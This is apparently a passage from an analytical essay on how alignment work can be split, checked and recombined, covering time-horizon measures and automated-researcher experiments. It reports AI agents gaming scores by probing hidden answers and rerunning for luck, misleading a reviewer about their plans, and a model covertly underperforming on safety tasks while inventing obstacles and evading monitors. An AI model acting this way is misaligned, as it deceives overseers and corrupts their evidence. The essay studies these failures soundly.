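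The Forecasting Research Institute came closest to this when it asked participants how they would revise their estimates if particular questions turned out one way or the other by 2030. The questions that mattered most to the concerned group tended to be about alignment and alignment research. For the sceptics, they tended to be about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power in harmful ways. This suggests that beliefs about solvability influence the estimates of the concerned group much more than those of the sceptics, who mostly doubt that a solution will be needed. But one of the best questions was expected to close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups' estimates, or 1.2 percentage points out of 22.7. These figures also depend on participants' predictions about how they would change their own minds.

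### When the origin of a belief matters

The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a dream of a snake seizing its own tail. Chemists accepted the ring because it explained which compounds benzene forms, and the dream gave them no reason to reject it. Dismissing a belief because of where it came from is called the *genetic fallacy*, a name the philosophers Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel used in 1934.

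Ahmed and colleagues say that understanding the community's culture is crucial to evaluating its claims, but this is true of only some claims. Anyone with the training can check the proofs about debate, regardless of who funded them. Nobody can check a 25% estimate of extinction that way, so a reader who relies on it is trusting the judgement of the people who gave it, and needs to know how they came to be the ones answering.

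Suppose that people who study a certain premise carefully accept it 60% of the time if it is true and 40% of the time if it is false. Someone who starts out undecided then learns that ten members of a field, who judged independently, all accept it. How much they should learn from this depends on who joins the field:

| | Everyone joins equally | Doubters join a tenth as often |
|---|---|---|
| Members who accept the premise if it is true | 60% | 94% |
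| Members who accept it if it is false | 40% | 87% |
| Chance that it is true, given that all ten accept it | 98% | 68% |

In the second column, nearly everyone would agree even if the premise were false. Their agreement is still evidence, but weak evidence.

Alignment research probably selects for people who believe a solution exists. People who are sure there is none have little reason to spend their careers looking for one, and people who think the problem is nearly solved have a reason to leave, as Garriga-Alonso did. Those who remain will mostly think alignment is hard but possible, whether or not it is. Their agreement on this should therefore count for less than their agreement on something that didn't influence their choice of job, such as whether a particular training method works.

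Sceptics are selected too. Superforecasters earn the title on questions that mostly resolve within a year or so, where assuming that little will change is a good strategy, but that strategy may work badly for a question about 2100. Companies also filter what the public hears. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company set "a much, much lower bar" for claims about how good AI will be than for claims about its dangers.

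Selection makes dissent more informative. One member who rejects the premise roughly halves the odds that it is true in the second column of the table, but cuts them by only a third in the first. The February survey seems to be an example. Its respondents leaned slightly towards spending less on takeover by misaligned AI, the danger many people would expect them to care about most. But one commenter objected that the organisers had given attendees a reading list that promoted a rival danger, people using AI to seize power. The organisers replied that attendees' votes had soon determined which essays were prominent, and that many people had probably answered the survey before reading them. The lean also came almost entirely from respondents who expected human-level AI after 2032, so some of them may have thought only that the danger was less urgent.

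## Testing the assumptions against experiments

Experiments are better evidence for a premise than agreement within a field, because a sceptic can run them too. By late 2026, researchers had run several experiments relevant to the division, checking and recombination premises.

### From book summaries to a proof

Early trials of dividing up intellectual work were small. Ought used film reviews, and OpenAI used whole books. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) had a version of GPT-3 summarise short passages, then summarise the summaries, until one summary covered the book. The people training the model could judge each step without reading the book. About 5% of the final summaries were as good as human ones, but many read like lists of events. This is a problem with recombining the pieces, since a worker who sees one passage at a time can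 easily drop a detail that matters two hundred pages later. Current models can read a whole novel at once, so this task no longer requires the method.

Mathematics offers a much stronger case. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge found the proof with Claude, as Understanding AI (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

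A proof in Lean consists of many small results, each with its assumptions and conclusion stated exactly. A later step can use an earlier result only as stated, and the computer rejects any step that doesn't fit. Under similar rules, the worker who measured the village hall in feet would have had to define what "10" meant, and the mismatch would have stopped the calculation. The checking and recombination premises therefore hold by design for formal proofs, however many people or machines share the work.

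People still have to confirm that the final statement is the Riemann hypothesis and that the proof adds no assumptions. Lean's community certified the proof the next day, after several independent checks (Lean and Mathlib communities 2026, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*). A 76,000-line version followed on 25 November, and the mathematician Michael Rubinstein (2026) reported computer checks of both versions in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. Reading one line a second without a break would take more than six months for the first version and about 21 hours for the second. The length greatly affects whether a person can learn anything from the proof, though not whether the theorem is true.

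Two months earlier, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, had objected to treating famous problems as a benchmark. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Terence Tao and colleagues (2026) accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but argued that a solution is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. Lean can check a solution but not whether anybody understands why the theorem is true, so how far the proof settles the problem depends on whether the problem was to prove the theorem or to understand it.

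The proof is also limited evidence about alignment, because mathematicians had an exact statement to prove. Nobody has written an equally exact statement of "this model will not deceive its developers", so Lean cannot check a proof of it.

### What a time horizon measures

For less exact work, the best-known measure of how well AI handles long tasks is METR's *time horizon*. METR pays skilled people to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times the ones who succeed. It then runs an AI model on the same tasks and fits a curve of the model's success rate against the human times. The time horizon is the task length at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time.

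*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the measure when the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported that by November 2026 public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. The horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

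In a note on common misreadings, METR (2026) describes a model's horizon as the amount of serial human labour that the model can replace with a 50% success rate. A 27-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model can work alone for 27 hours, since models usually finish much faster than people do.

Time horizons show how models perform on serial work, which is hard to hand out in pieces. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a task has to be a coherent unit of work that nobody can trivially split. A thousand separate one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. A company whose work divides easily could get far more than 27 hours of labour out of such a model by running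 many copies.

### A constant rate of failure

Success half the time is too little for most purposes. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple way to estimate the rest. Suppose a model has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, measured in human time. Its success rate then falls like the amount of a radioactive substance. If T is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is

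P(success) = 2^(−t/T).

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours completes a 54-hour task a quarter of the time. The 80% horizon is roughly a third of the 50% horizon, because three stretches at 80% each give about a 51% chance of success (0.8^3). The exact fraction is ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 0.322, which puts this model's 80% horizon at about 8.7 hours.

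One would expect this if a long task were a chain of steps and the model had to get every step right, never going back to repair a mistake. The watchmaker Tempus has a similar problem, because he loses the whole watch at the first interruption. Ord found that the curve fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve, with one fewer parameter.

The model also lets us estimate how much checking helps. Suppose a 27-hour task splits into 27 one-hour pieces. At this failure rate, the AI gets each piece right about 97.5% of the time and all 27 right half the time. If a perfect checker inspects every piece and the AI gets a second try at any piece that fails, the chance of finishing the task rises to 98%. If the checker misses a fifth of the errors, the chance is 86%. Without a checker, splitting the task leaves the chance at 50%.

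The calculation assumes that a second try is as likely to work as the first, which often isn't true. METR found that among tasks that took people 90 minutes to three hours, close to GPT-5's horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest, which are the only tasks where retrying helps.

### Does the failure rate fall as a task goes on?

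Ord noticed that people don't fit the constant rate. In METR's data, they completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. A constant rate would imply that they complete about 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20%. This may be because people notice and correct their earlier mistakes.

Hamilton (2026) refitted the data with a Weibull curve, which engineers use for parts that fail more or less often as they age. It adds a shape parameter, κ:

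P(success) = 2^(−(t/T)^κ).

When κ is 1, this is Ord's model. When κ is below 1, the failure rate falls as the task goes on, so an AI model that has worked through the first hours without failing is less likely to fail in the next one. Hamilton's estimates of κ were below 1 for every AI model. They were between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models, and 0.37 for people. Larger models failed less often overall, but their κ was no closer to the human value.

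Ord accepted this in February 2026. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, puts most AI models at about 0.6. The change makes a model with a given 50% horizon better at very long tasks and worse at short ones that it has to get right:

| Required chance of success | Longest task at a constant rate | Longest task if κ is 0.9 | Longest task if κ is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours | 27 hours | 27 hours |
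| 80% | 8.7 hours | 7.7 hours | 4.1 hours |
| 90% | 4.1 hours | 3.3 hours | 1.2 hours |
| 99% | 23 minutes | 15 minutes | 1.4 minutes |

A developer who needs 99% reliability would therefore have to check the work after every stretch that would take a human 23 minutes according to one curve, or a minute and a half according to another. We can't tell from the data which curve is right. Hamilton found that the Weibull curve fitted seven models better and METR's curve seven others. Ord notes that the two curves differ about twentyfold on the 99% horizon and concludes that this horizon is deeply uncertain.

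The 27-hour figure is also rough. METR (2026) reported that correcting one modelling mistake had reduced recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. For a 27-hour horizon, that is a range of about 12 to 62 hours.

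As *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* explains, "80% success" can refer to a task of average difficulty for its length or to a task picked at random. Suppose a model succeeds at an easy eight-hour task 95% of the time, a typical one 80% and a hard one 20%. Its 80% horizon is eight hours in the first sense but not in the second, because its average over the three tasks is 65%.

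### The same steps in a longer task

Hamilton's result doesn't show that models become more reliable as they work. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a 10% chance of failure in every hour, and half are hard, with a 50% chance. Across all tasks, 30% of attempts fail in the first hour. Most of these failures are on hard tasks, so by the fifth hour the remaining attempts are mainly on easy ones, and only about 13% of them fail in that hour. The overall failure rate has more than halved, although the rate for each kind of task has stayed the same.

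Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that a Weibull curve with κ below 1 could come from tasks that each have a falling, constant or even rising failure rate. More measurements of the same kind wouldn't distinguish these cases, because each task has only one length and METR records only whether the model completed it.

Zhao also tested an assumption behind the whole discussion, that the first part of a long task is as hard as the same work done alone. In the test, a model starts with a number, multiplies it by the first entry in one list, adds the first entry in another, and repeats this with the next entries. Starting from 3, for example, it might multiply by 2 and add 1 to get 7. A 24-step task was identical to the first half of a 48-step task, so any difference in the first 24 answers had to come from the added length.

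The open model Qwen3-8B got all of the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs (87%) of the short task, but in only 573 of 800 runs (72%) of the long one, although the sums were identical. The success rate of a second model, gpt-oss-20b, fell by 31.5 percentage points when Zhao doubled its task from 48 steps to 96. For both models, the largest part of the drop seemed to come from the longer lists of numbers in the question, which added only 144 tokens for Qwen3-8B.

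Zhao then gave Qwen3-8B steps 25 to 48 as a fresh task, starting from the correct 24th answer. Its error rate fell back to roughly the level of a short task. This is good evidence for dividing work up, provided someone knows the correct answer at the point of division. If a model starts the second half from its own wrong answer, its later results will be wrong even if it does each remaining step correctly.

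These were small models doing an artificial task, and real work may not behave the same way. The result is still a reason to doubt that METR's curve shows what happens within a task. Zhao reanalysed METR's data using repeated runs, and the failure rate appeared to rise as a task went on for five of the most capable models in an older release. But that conclusion also depends on the assumption that the early part of a long task is no harder than a short task, which failed in the small-model experiments.

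### Nine agents and a score to raise

METR can measure a time horizon only on work it can score. Its November update also included tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that none of the evaluations models designed for METR's researchers were useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. How much AI can help with alignment research therefore depends heavily on how much of that research consists of *outcome-graded tasks*, whose success a trusted measure can score automatically.

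In April 2026 Anthropic reported an experiment that gave such a task to AI agents. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 try to train a strong model using only a weaker model's answers. The weaker model, a small one, guessed which of two chatbot replies people would prefer, and the agents had to use these unreliable guesses to train a model eight times its size. Success was measured by performance gap recovered, the measure a commenter on Leike's post had doubted. The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments, shared results on a forum and sent their predictions to a separate computer for scoring.

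Two human researchers had spent seven days tuning four known methods, and the best of these recovered 0.23 of the gap. The agents recovered 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000. Wen and colleagues say that understanding and checking the agents' solutions took them far less time than devising them would have. This supports Leike's claim that evaluating research is easier than producing it, at least for research that people can still follow.

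The agents also tried to raise the score in ways that had nothing to do with the problem:

- On maths questions, one noticed that the most common answer was usually correct and ignored the weak model altogether.
- On coding questions, agents ran the code to find out whether it worked instead of training a model to judge it.
- Some trained the same method from many random starting points and kept the luckiest result.
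- Some worked out the hidden answers. An agent could change one prediction, submit the set again, and see whether the score went up.

None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found others. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the company detected and disqualified such entries. But the agents could submit as often as they liked, so even without such tricks they would tend to settle on methods that happened to suit that test.

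A better check is to try the methods on other tasks. The best method recovered 0.94 of the gap on maths and 0.47 on coding, which was still about twice the human baseline. The second-best recovered 0.75 on maths but reduced performance on coding.

Anthropic also tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using its production training systems. The gain of 0.5 points was within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but according to the full report it had recovered 0.78, while the best method recovered 0.97. The method combines the weak model's guess with the strong model's own leanings, and Sonnet's leanings were too faint to help, though Wen and colleagues suspect they measured them badly. This one failure is weak evidence about the other methods, but the 0.97 result still has no demonstrated use in a real product.

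The trial is also relevant to Pfau's worry that copies of a model make the same mistakes. When all nine agents started with the same instructions, they soon converged on a few approaches and made less progress. Giving each a different, deliberately vague starting point largely fixed this. A little outside direction can therefore make copies explore different ideas, though nobody tested whether it also makes them notice different errors.

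Anthropic chose a problem it describes as "unusually well-suited to automation", because a single number defines success. The company hopes better methods for this problem could later help train models to judge work that has no such number, but the experiment didn't test this.

### Ten faults and a hidden test

In August 2026 Anthropic published a follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, with stronger safeguards against gaming. Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 repair ten known faults in small open models. The faults included deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals.

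The researchers scored each method on three to five benchmarks for each fault. They combined the results with a geometric mean to make it hard to exploit a single benchmark. A method that closed 90% of the gap to a perfect score on two benchmarks and none of it on a third got zero. The agents never saw the test questions and had to describe each method before seeing its results. Another copy of Claude checked the code for shortcuts.

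For every fault, the leading method improved scores on another benchmark that the agents didn't know about. The selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. When the agents optimised against a single benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over. A varied set of tests therefore seems to make the checking premise considerably safer.

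The agents also beat 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours to write down an idea. Chen and colleagues don't call this a direct comparison, because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas. The agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts, which favours lucky results. The result is better evidence that many attempts by agents can replace some expertise than that the agents had better ideas.

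The researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's other abilities, but with a few hundred questions per test, they could rule out only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points. Scores for following instructions fell for all ten reported methods, including drops of 9.5 to 12 points for five of them, but none of these drops was large enough to trigger a rejection. Anthropic summarised the fixes as working "without degrading capabilities", which is a stronger claim than the test results justify.

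A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agent reran the same method in the hope of a better score, but in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer about its plan. No detected cheating made it into the reported results. The monitor was itself Claude Opus 4.8, and it relied partly on agents writing down what they were doing. It could have missed cheating that agents also concealed in their reasoning, so the true rate could be higher. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

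Leike's plan needs a model that can align its successor, and the last part of the study tested something close to that. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8, which hadn't yet had most of its alignment training. Training on this data closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. However, the two models were only two points apart on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so the step up in capability was small. Sonnet was also optimising against the same kind of automated audit that produced the final score.

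All ten faults already had names and tests. Chen and colleagues point out that agents have nothing to test their repairs against if a fault is too new or too rare to have a benchmark. The researchers also didn't check whether the repairs survive long training on other tasks, which is when Hubinger expects the harder problems to appear.

### Worse work that looks like hard work

An automated researcher might also do poor work on purpose, or at least without admitting it. In November 2026 OpenAI found an example of this in its own model, GPT-6 Astra. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that staff had seen the model abandon solutions that worked and invent obstacles. To measure the effect, OpenAI gave it matched coding tasks described either as safety research or as research on making AI more capable. The model completed about 10% of the graded items in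 the safety versions and about 16% in the capability versions. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

A reviewer who saw only the 10% score on the safety tasks could reasonably have concluded that the tasks were hard. OpenAI could see the problem because it had a matched set for comparison. Such a comparison is possible for coding tasks with graded items, but for an open-ended research question nobody knows what a full effort would have produced. OpenAI's monitors also mostly missed the behaviour.

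The gap was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the tasks, some of which involved teaching models to evade monitoring. It isn't evidence that the model was secretly trying to stop people from aligning it. OpenAI says an open refusal would arguably have been right in many of those cases. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, but OpenAI didn't find the exact cause. For Leike's plan, the secrecy may matter more than the reason, because a team can work around a model that refuses openly but may draw false conclusions from one that quietly does less.

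### Training on cases and training on reasons

Repairing faults one at a time produces an aligned model only if the repairs accumulate, which Yudkowsky doubts. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues, May 2026) partly tests this assumption on older Claude models.

Training a model directly on cases like those in a test of its behaviour improved its results on that test but not on separate audits. Training a model to advise people on their ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero, even though giving advice is different from facing a dilemma itself. It also helped to train a model on stories of AI systems behaving well, and on documents about the constitution in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should act and why.

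The first result counts against a simple form of the recombination premise, in which a developer lists the bad behaviours, trains each one away and expects the model to behave well. The other results suggest that developers can get more from training that gives reasons, which a model may be able to apply to situations its training didn't cover.

The experiments don't show that the models hold the values they learned to explain. Someone can give excellent advice about honesty and still lie, and a model might only have learned to recognise ethical dilemmas. A score near zero on one test also doesn't show how the model would behave in situations unlike those in the test. In December 2026 Jack Lindsey, of Anthropic's interpretability team, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change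 its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Training on reasons therefore looks like an improvement, but not yet a dependable way to make a model behave well everywhere.

### Safe agents in unsafe teams

Companies increasingly run AI agents in groups, which raises another form of the recombination question, whether agents that behave well alone will also behave well as a team. Shen and colleagues (2026) found that teams of agents acted less safely than single agents. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) used software and consulting tasks to look for the cause.

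Much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams checked for problems less often, and when they came across one, they were more likely to ignore it or pass it on. Group chats and mutual criticism didn't reliably help. Naming one agent as safety lead did help, as did having a coordinator publish a safety specification.

Adding agents can reduce safety. Suppose an agent working alone checks for a certain problem 90% of the time, but in a team of five, each agent assumes that another will check and does so itself only 20% of the time. Even if they decide independently, the chance that at least one of them checks is just 67% (1 − 0.8^5).

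The remedies that worked made somebody responsible for the work as a whole. The failures weren't inevitable, since the same models became safer when the organisation around them changed. But the study covered only two kinds of task, and a safety lead that catches an ordinary oversight might not catch an agent deliberately hiding something.

Bad results in a group can have causes other than diffusion of responsibility. *Worse Together* (Paliskara and colleagues, 2026) simulated four settings in which people shared resources. Outcomes for the group were worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everybody. If several farmers share a well, for instance, each agent may do exactly what its farmer asked by getting that farmer as much water as possible, and the well can still run dry. Checking each agent more carefully wouldn't reveal a fault, because the problem comes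 from how their aims combine. A single shared agent avoids that conflict in a simulation, but real users would first have to agree on who controls it and whose needs come first.

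## Weighing the sociotechnical and STS critiques

Farmers who share a well have to agree on who gets how much water before an engineer can build an agent to share it out fairly. Sociotechnical critics of alignment research think that much of the difficulty lies in reaching agreements like this one. These critics deny different premises, though people often group them together. Some doubt that alignment has a fixed target to check a system against. Others doubt that engineers can make a model safe apart from the setting where people use it. Others mainly deny that a technical solution would be enough, arguing that it could still leave people badly off.

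### Loading the values later

*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel 2020) divides the alignment problem into a technical part, how to make an AI system reliably follow a set of values, and a normative part, which values it should follow. Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, used the name "simple thesis" for the view that engineers can finish the technical part and load whatever values people like afterwards. People who hold this version of the division premise sometimes assume that the normative part can be left until later.

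Gabriel doubts the simple thesis because, as Grietzer later argued, a training method may suit some values better than others. Reinforcement learning produces systems that maximise total reward, which fits a morality of maximising total happiness better than one based on rights. A hospital system might add up the health of its patients and lose 500 points whenever it tests a drug on someone without consent. It would still run a secret test on one patient if that helped 501 people by a point each, although a patient's right to refuse can't be outweighed by such a total. Engineers can impose limits instead, but Gabriel notes that the most promising method requires them to specify every limit in advance and tends to enforce the limits only approximately.

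If a system learns values from people's behaviour, somebody still has to decide whose behaviour it learns from, and people don't always do what they should. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) adds that data for some targets cost more or are less reliable than data for others. A developer can find out right away whether a user liked some advice, but may need years to find out whether it was good for them.

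Gabriel wrote before developers could give a model its values in ordinary prose. Anthropic now trains Claude on a written constitution, where a sentence about consent is as easy to write as one about happiness. That makes the simple thesis more plausible for stating values, but it remains doubtful for getting a model to follow them, since alignment training often generalises poorly. Gabriel claimed only that the methods may influence which values people can encode. That is a good reason to work on the technical and normative parts together, but it doesn't prove them inseparable.

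### Which grain makes the heap

If someone removes grains from a heap of sand one at a time, it eventually stops being a heap, but nobody can say which grain made the difference. Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, use this puzzle to sort views about what "safe" means. Some people believe there is an exact boundary that nobody has found yet, and want AI systems to learn it from people's preferences. Others believe that no single description can capture what everyone values, and tend to favour refusing systems that impose one. A third group believes the boundary is wherever a community agrees to put it, and looks for agreed measures of fair outcomes. Dobbe and colleagues think developers need all of these kinds of feedback, and that mathematics alone can't determine what counts as safe.

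Suppose a care home wants a system that detects falls. It would catch 95% of falls with cameras in the bedrooms and 80% without them. If the developers don't know how residents feel about cameras, they can ask. But if half the residents want the cameras and half would hate them, the developers can't find out which system is right by doing more surveys, because the home has no standard for weighing privacy against broken hips. Dobbe and colleagues call this second problem *normative indeterminacy*, as opposed to uncertainty. They borrow the term *hard choice* from the philosopher Ruth Chang, for cases where neither option is better but it may matter a great deal which one people choose.

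An engineer who has to build the system anyway might decide that one filmed bedroom counts as much as a tenth of a missed fall. In the code, that number looks like a technical setting. Dobbe and colleagues want developers to disclose such choices, let the people affected argue about them, and treat dissent as a sign that the specification may need to change.

This is a strong argument against letting engineers make the choice unnoticed, but it doesn't show that alignment has no target. A vague concept can still have clear cases. Nobody can say exactly how many grains make a heap, but one is clearly too few and a truckload is clearly enough. Likewise, residents who disagree about cameras would nearly all object to a system that locked the staff out of the building. Gabriel distinguishes a *minimalist* conception of alignment, which ties AI to some plausible set of human values and avoids unsafe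 outcomes, from a *maximalist* one, which aims for the best values for a whole society. Vagueness is mostly a problem for the maximalist conception. Yudkowsky's standard for success is about as minimalist as possible, since it tolerates a considerable chance of mass death.

The reply works less well for harms that build up slowly, such as a gradual loss of human influence, because people could disagree for years about whether the disaster had begun. Gabriel also expects people may eventually want more than the minimum, since a safe system can still be far from what is best.

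### Aligned enough, for whom, and at what cost

*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) compares alignment to what economists call a principal-agent problem, in which one party acts on another's behalf. For example, an estate agent may want a quick sale when the seller wants a high price, and the seller can't see how many buyers the agent has called. If the sellers are a divorcing couple, they may also disagree about what they want. LaCroix calls these the axes of objectives, information and principals, where the principals are the people whose interests count.

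In LaCroix's main example, a police force tries to reduce crime by using AI to predict where it will happen. The system learns from arrest records, which reflect where the police have been as well as where crime is. Residents of heavily policed districts usually can't inspect the system and have little say in its design. Improvement on one axis can make another worse. For instance, consulting more residents gives the designers more conflicting demands to combine into one objective.

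LaCroix infers that alignment gets harder as a system becomes more general, spreads to more settings and affects more kinds of people. AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, is at the easy end because it has a precise objective and few people to satisfy. For general systems, LaCroix regards talk of "solving" alignment as a category mistake and would ask whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and what is given up to achieve this. Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021) had made a related point in *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, that most technical discussion of alignment deals with the case of one person with one agent.

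LaCroix goes too far in claiming that, for sufficiently complex objectives, nobody can measure degrees of misalignment even in principle. LaCroix argues that anyone with a reliable measure of the gap between a system's objective and the true goal could use it to write a better objective. But doctors can tell that one patient is gravely ill and another is recovering without having a formula for health. LaCroix also judges the policing systems misaligned without any complete measure. If degrees of misalignment were impossible to measure, it would be hard to test whether the problem grows with scale.

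The framework also fits the danger of takeover poorly. LaCroix holds that artificial agents have no values of their own, only objectives that people design. Pessimists worry about goals that training produces and nobody chose, but LaCroix places this problem mostly on the information axis. Information helps, but people who discover that a system has such goals still have to get rid of the system.

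The question "for whom?" has a partial answer in ordinary life. *Why “Solving Alignment” Is Likely a Category Mistake*, a forum post, compares alignment to marriage and geopolitics, which people maintain and never finish. A commenter replied that most societies already let adults run their own lives as long as they don't harm others, and that most AI companies' usage policies amount to the same rule. This rule settles many everyday requests, but it leaves open what counts as harm when, for example, one shop's AI agent drives another shop out of business.

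### Five traps around a bail decision

Engineers simplify a system by treating it as a box with inputs and outputs. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) draw on STS to describe five traps that researchers fall into when they bring this habit to making machine learning fair. They argue that fairness is a property of institutions such as courts and employers, not of the software they use. Their main example is a tool that scores the risk of releasing a defendant before trial.

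The *framing trap* is evaluating a tool without considering the people who act on its output. Suppose the tool recommends detaining 20% of defendants in each of two groups. Judges detain all of them, plus 10% of the remaining defendants in the first group and 25% in the second. The court then detains 28% of the first group and 40% of the second, even though the tool recommended detaining the same share of each.

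The *portability trap* is moving a tool to a setting where its assumptions no longer hold. If a hiring program wrongly passes a weak candidate, the employer holds an extra interview. A similar error rate in a bail tool could keep people in jail who should be free. Selbst and colleagues compare this to French generators that failed in West Africa because their designers hadn't considered how villagers would share them or pay for electricity.

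A designer falls into the *formalism trap* by taking a formula for the whole meaning of fairness. Journalists at ProPublica called COMPAS, a real risk score, unfair because its error rates differed between groups, while its maker called it fair because it was equally accurate for them. Both kinds of claim can be true of one tool, as these invented figures show:

| Out of 100 defendants | Group A | Group B |
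|---|---|---|
| Would reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| Flagged as high-risk | 50 | 20 |
| Flagged, and would reoffend | 40 (80% of those flagged) | 16 (80% of those flagged) |
| Flagged, but would not reoffend | 10 (20% of the harmless) | 4 (5% of the harmless) |

A flag predicts harm equally well in both groups, but harmless people in group A are four times as likely to get one. No calculation can show which kind of equality matters more. But a human judge who made the same decisions would have the same problem, so the arithmetic is no reason to prefer judges to software.

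The *ripple effect trap* is forgetting that people change once a tool is in use. Judges may start deferring to the score, and defendants may learn to lie when the questionnaire asks how many of their friends have been arrested. The *solutionism trap* is failing to consider that the best remedy may not involve technology. A court that wants fewer people in jail could release defendants charged with nonviolent crimes.

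Alignment researchers can fall into the same traps. An audit of a model on its own may miss what happens when a company connects it to a payment system and an employee approves whatever the model suggests. A model may also be safe for professional programmers but unsafe for a lonely teenager.

Selbst and colleagues accept some division of problems. They admit that designing for every social circumstance is "an overwhelming and impossible task", and advise researchers to include at least one technical and one social element in whatever they model. This is close to Simon's advice to divide a system where the links are weak. The judge and the score affect each other strongly, so it makes sense to study them together, while the court's heating can safely be left out.

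### Crashes and their causes

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) compared three of the original paper's five categories of accident with real cases. They found that investigators of two fatal crashes put much of the blame on how people used and supervised the systems.

In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. Its software failed to identify a pedestrian outside a crosswalk, and the operator was looking at a phone. Uber's managers could review how operators behaved but rarely did, and the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture". In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot hit a truck in Florida because the system couldn't tell the truck's white side from the sky. The driver could have taken over but didn't. The NTSB named overreliance on automation among the causes, and found that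 Tesla's way of checking drivers' attention didn't work well.

In both cases, a better detector would also have prevented the crash. But improving the detector can make the driver less attentive. Suppose a car fails dangerously on one trip in 1,000 and its driver misses 10% of the failures, so one trip in 10,000 ends in a crash. The maker then cuts the failures to one trip in 5,000. If the driver now trusts the car and misses 60% of the failures, the crash rate rises to 1.2 trips in 10,000, even though tests of the car alone would show a fivefold improvement.

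Raji and Dobbe's third category is scalable oversight. A Texas cancer centre spent $62 million over five years on an adviser based on IBM's Watson. Privacy law prevented the developers from using patient records, so they relied on guidelines and journal articles. The system, which learned from large bodies of evidence, couldn't adapt when a new drug changed lung cancer treatment based on results from 55 patients, only four of whom had lung cancer. Watson did better in genomics, where the data are structured and consistent. This fits LaCroix's view that narrow, well-specified tasks are easier.

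Raji and Dobbe chose their cases to fit the categories, so the cases show that organisational causes can be decisive but not how often they are. Some of their criticism also falls outside what Amodei and colleagues set out to explain. For example, Raji and Dobbe discuss the privacy of customers whose viewing records Netflix released for a contest. Netflix released the records deliberately, so this wasn't an accident in Amodei and colleagues' sense.

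Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, generalises from engineering practice, where specialists in system safety treat safety as a property of a whole system, including its operators and managers. Reliable parts therefore don't guarantee a safe system. Dobbe was responding to the International AI Safety Report, a survey by 96 experts, and acknowledges that they already recognise the need for this approach, though not in the executive summary.

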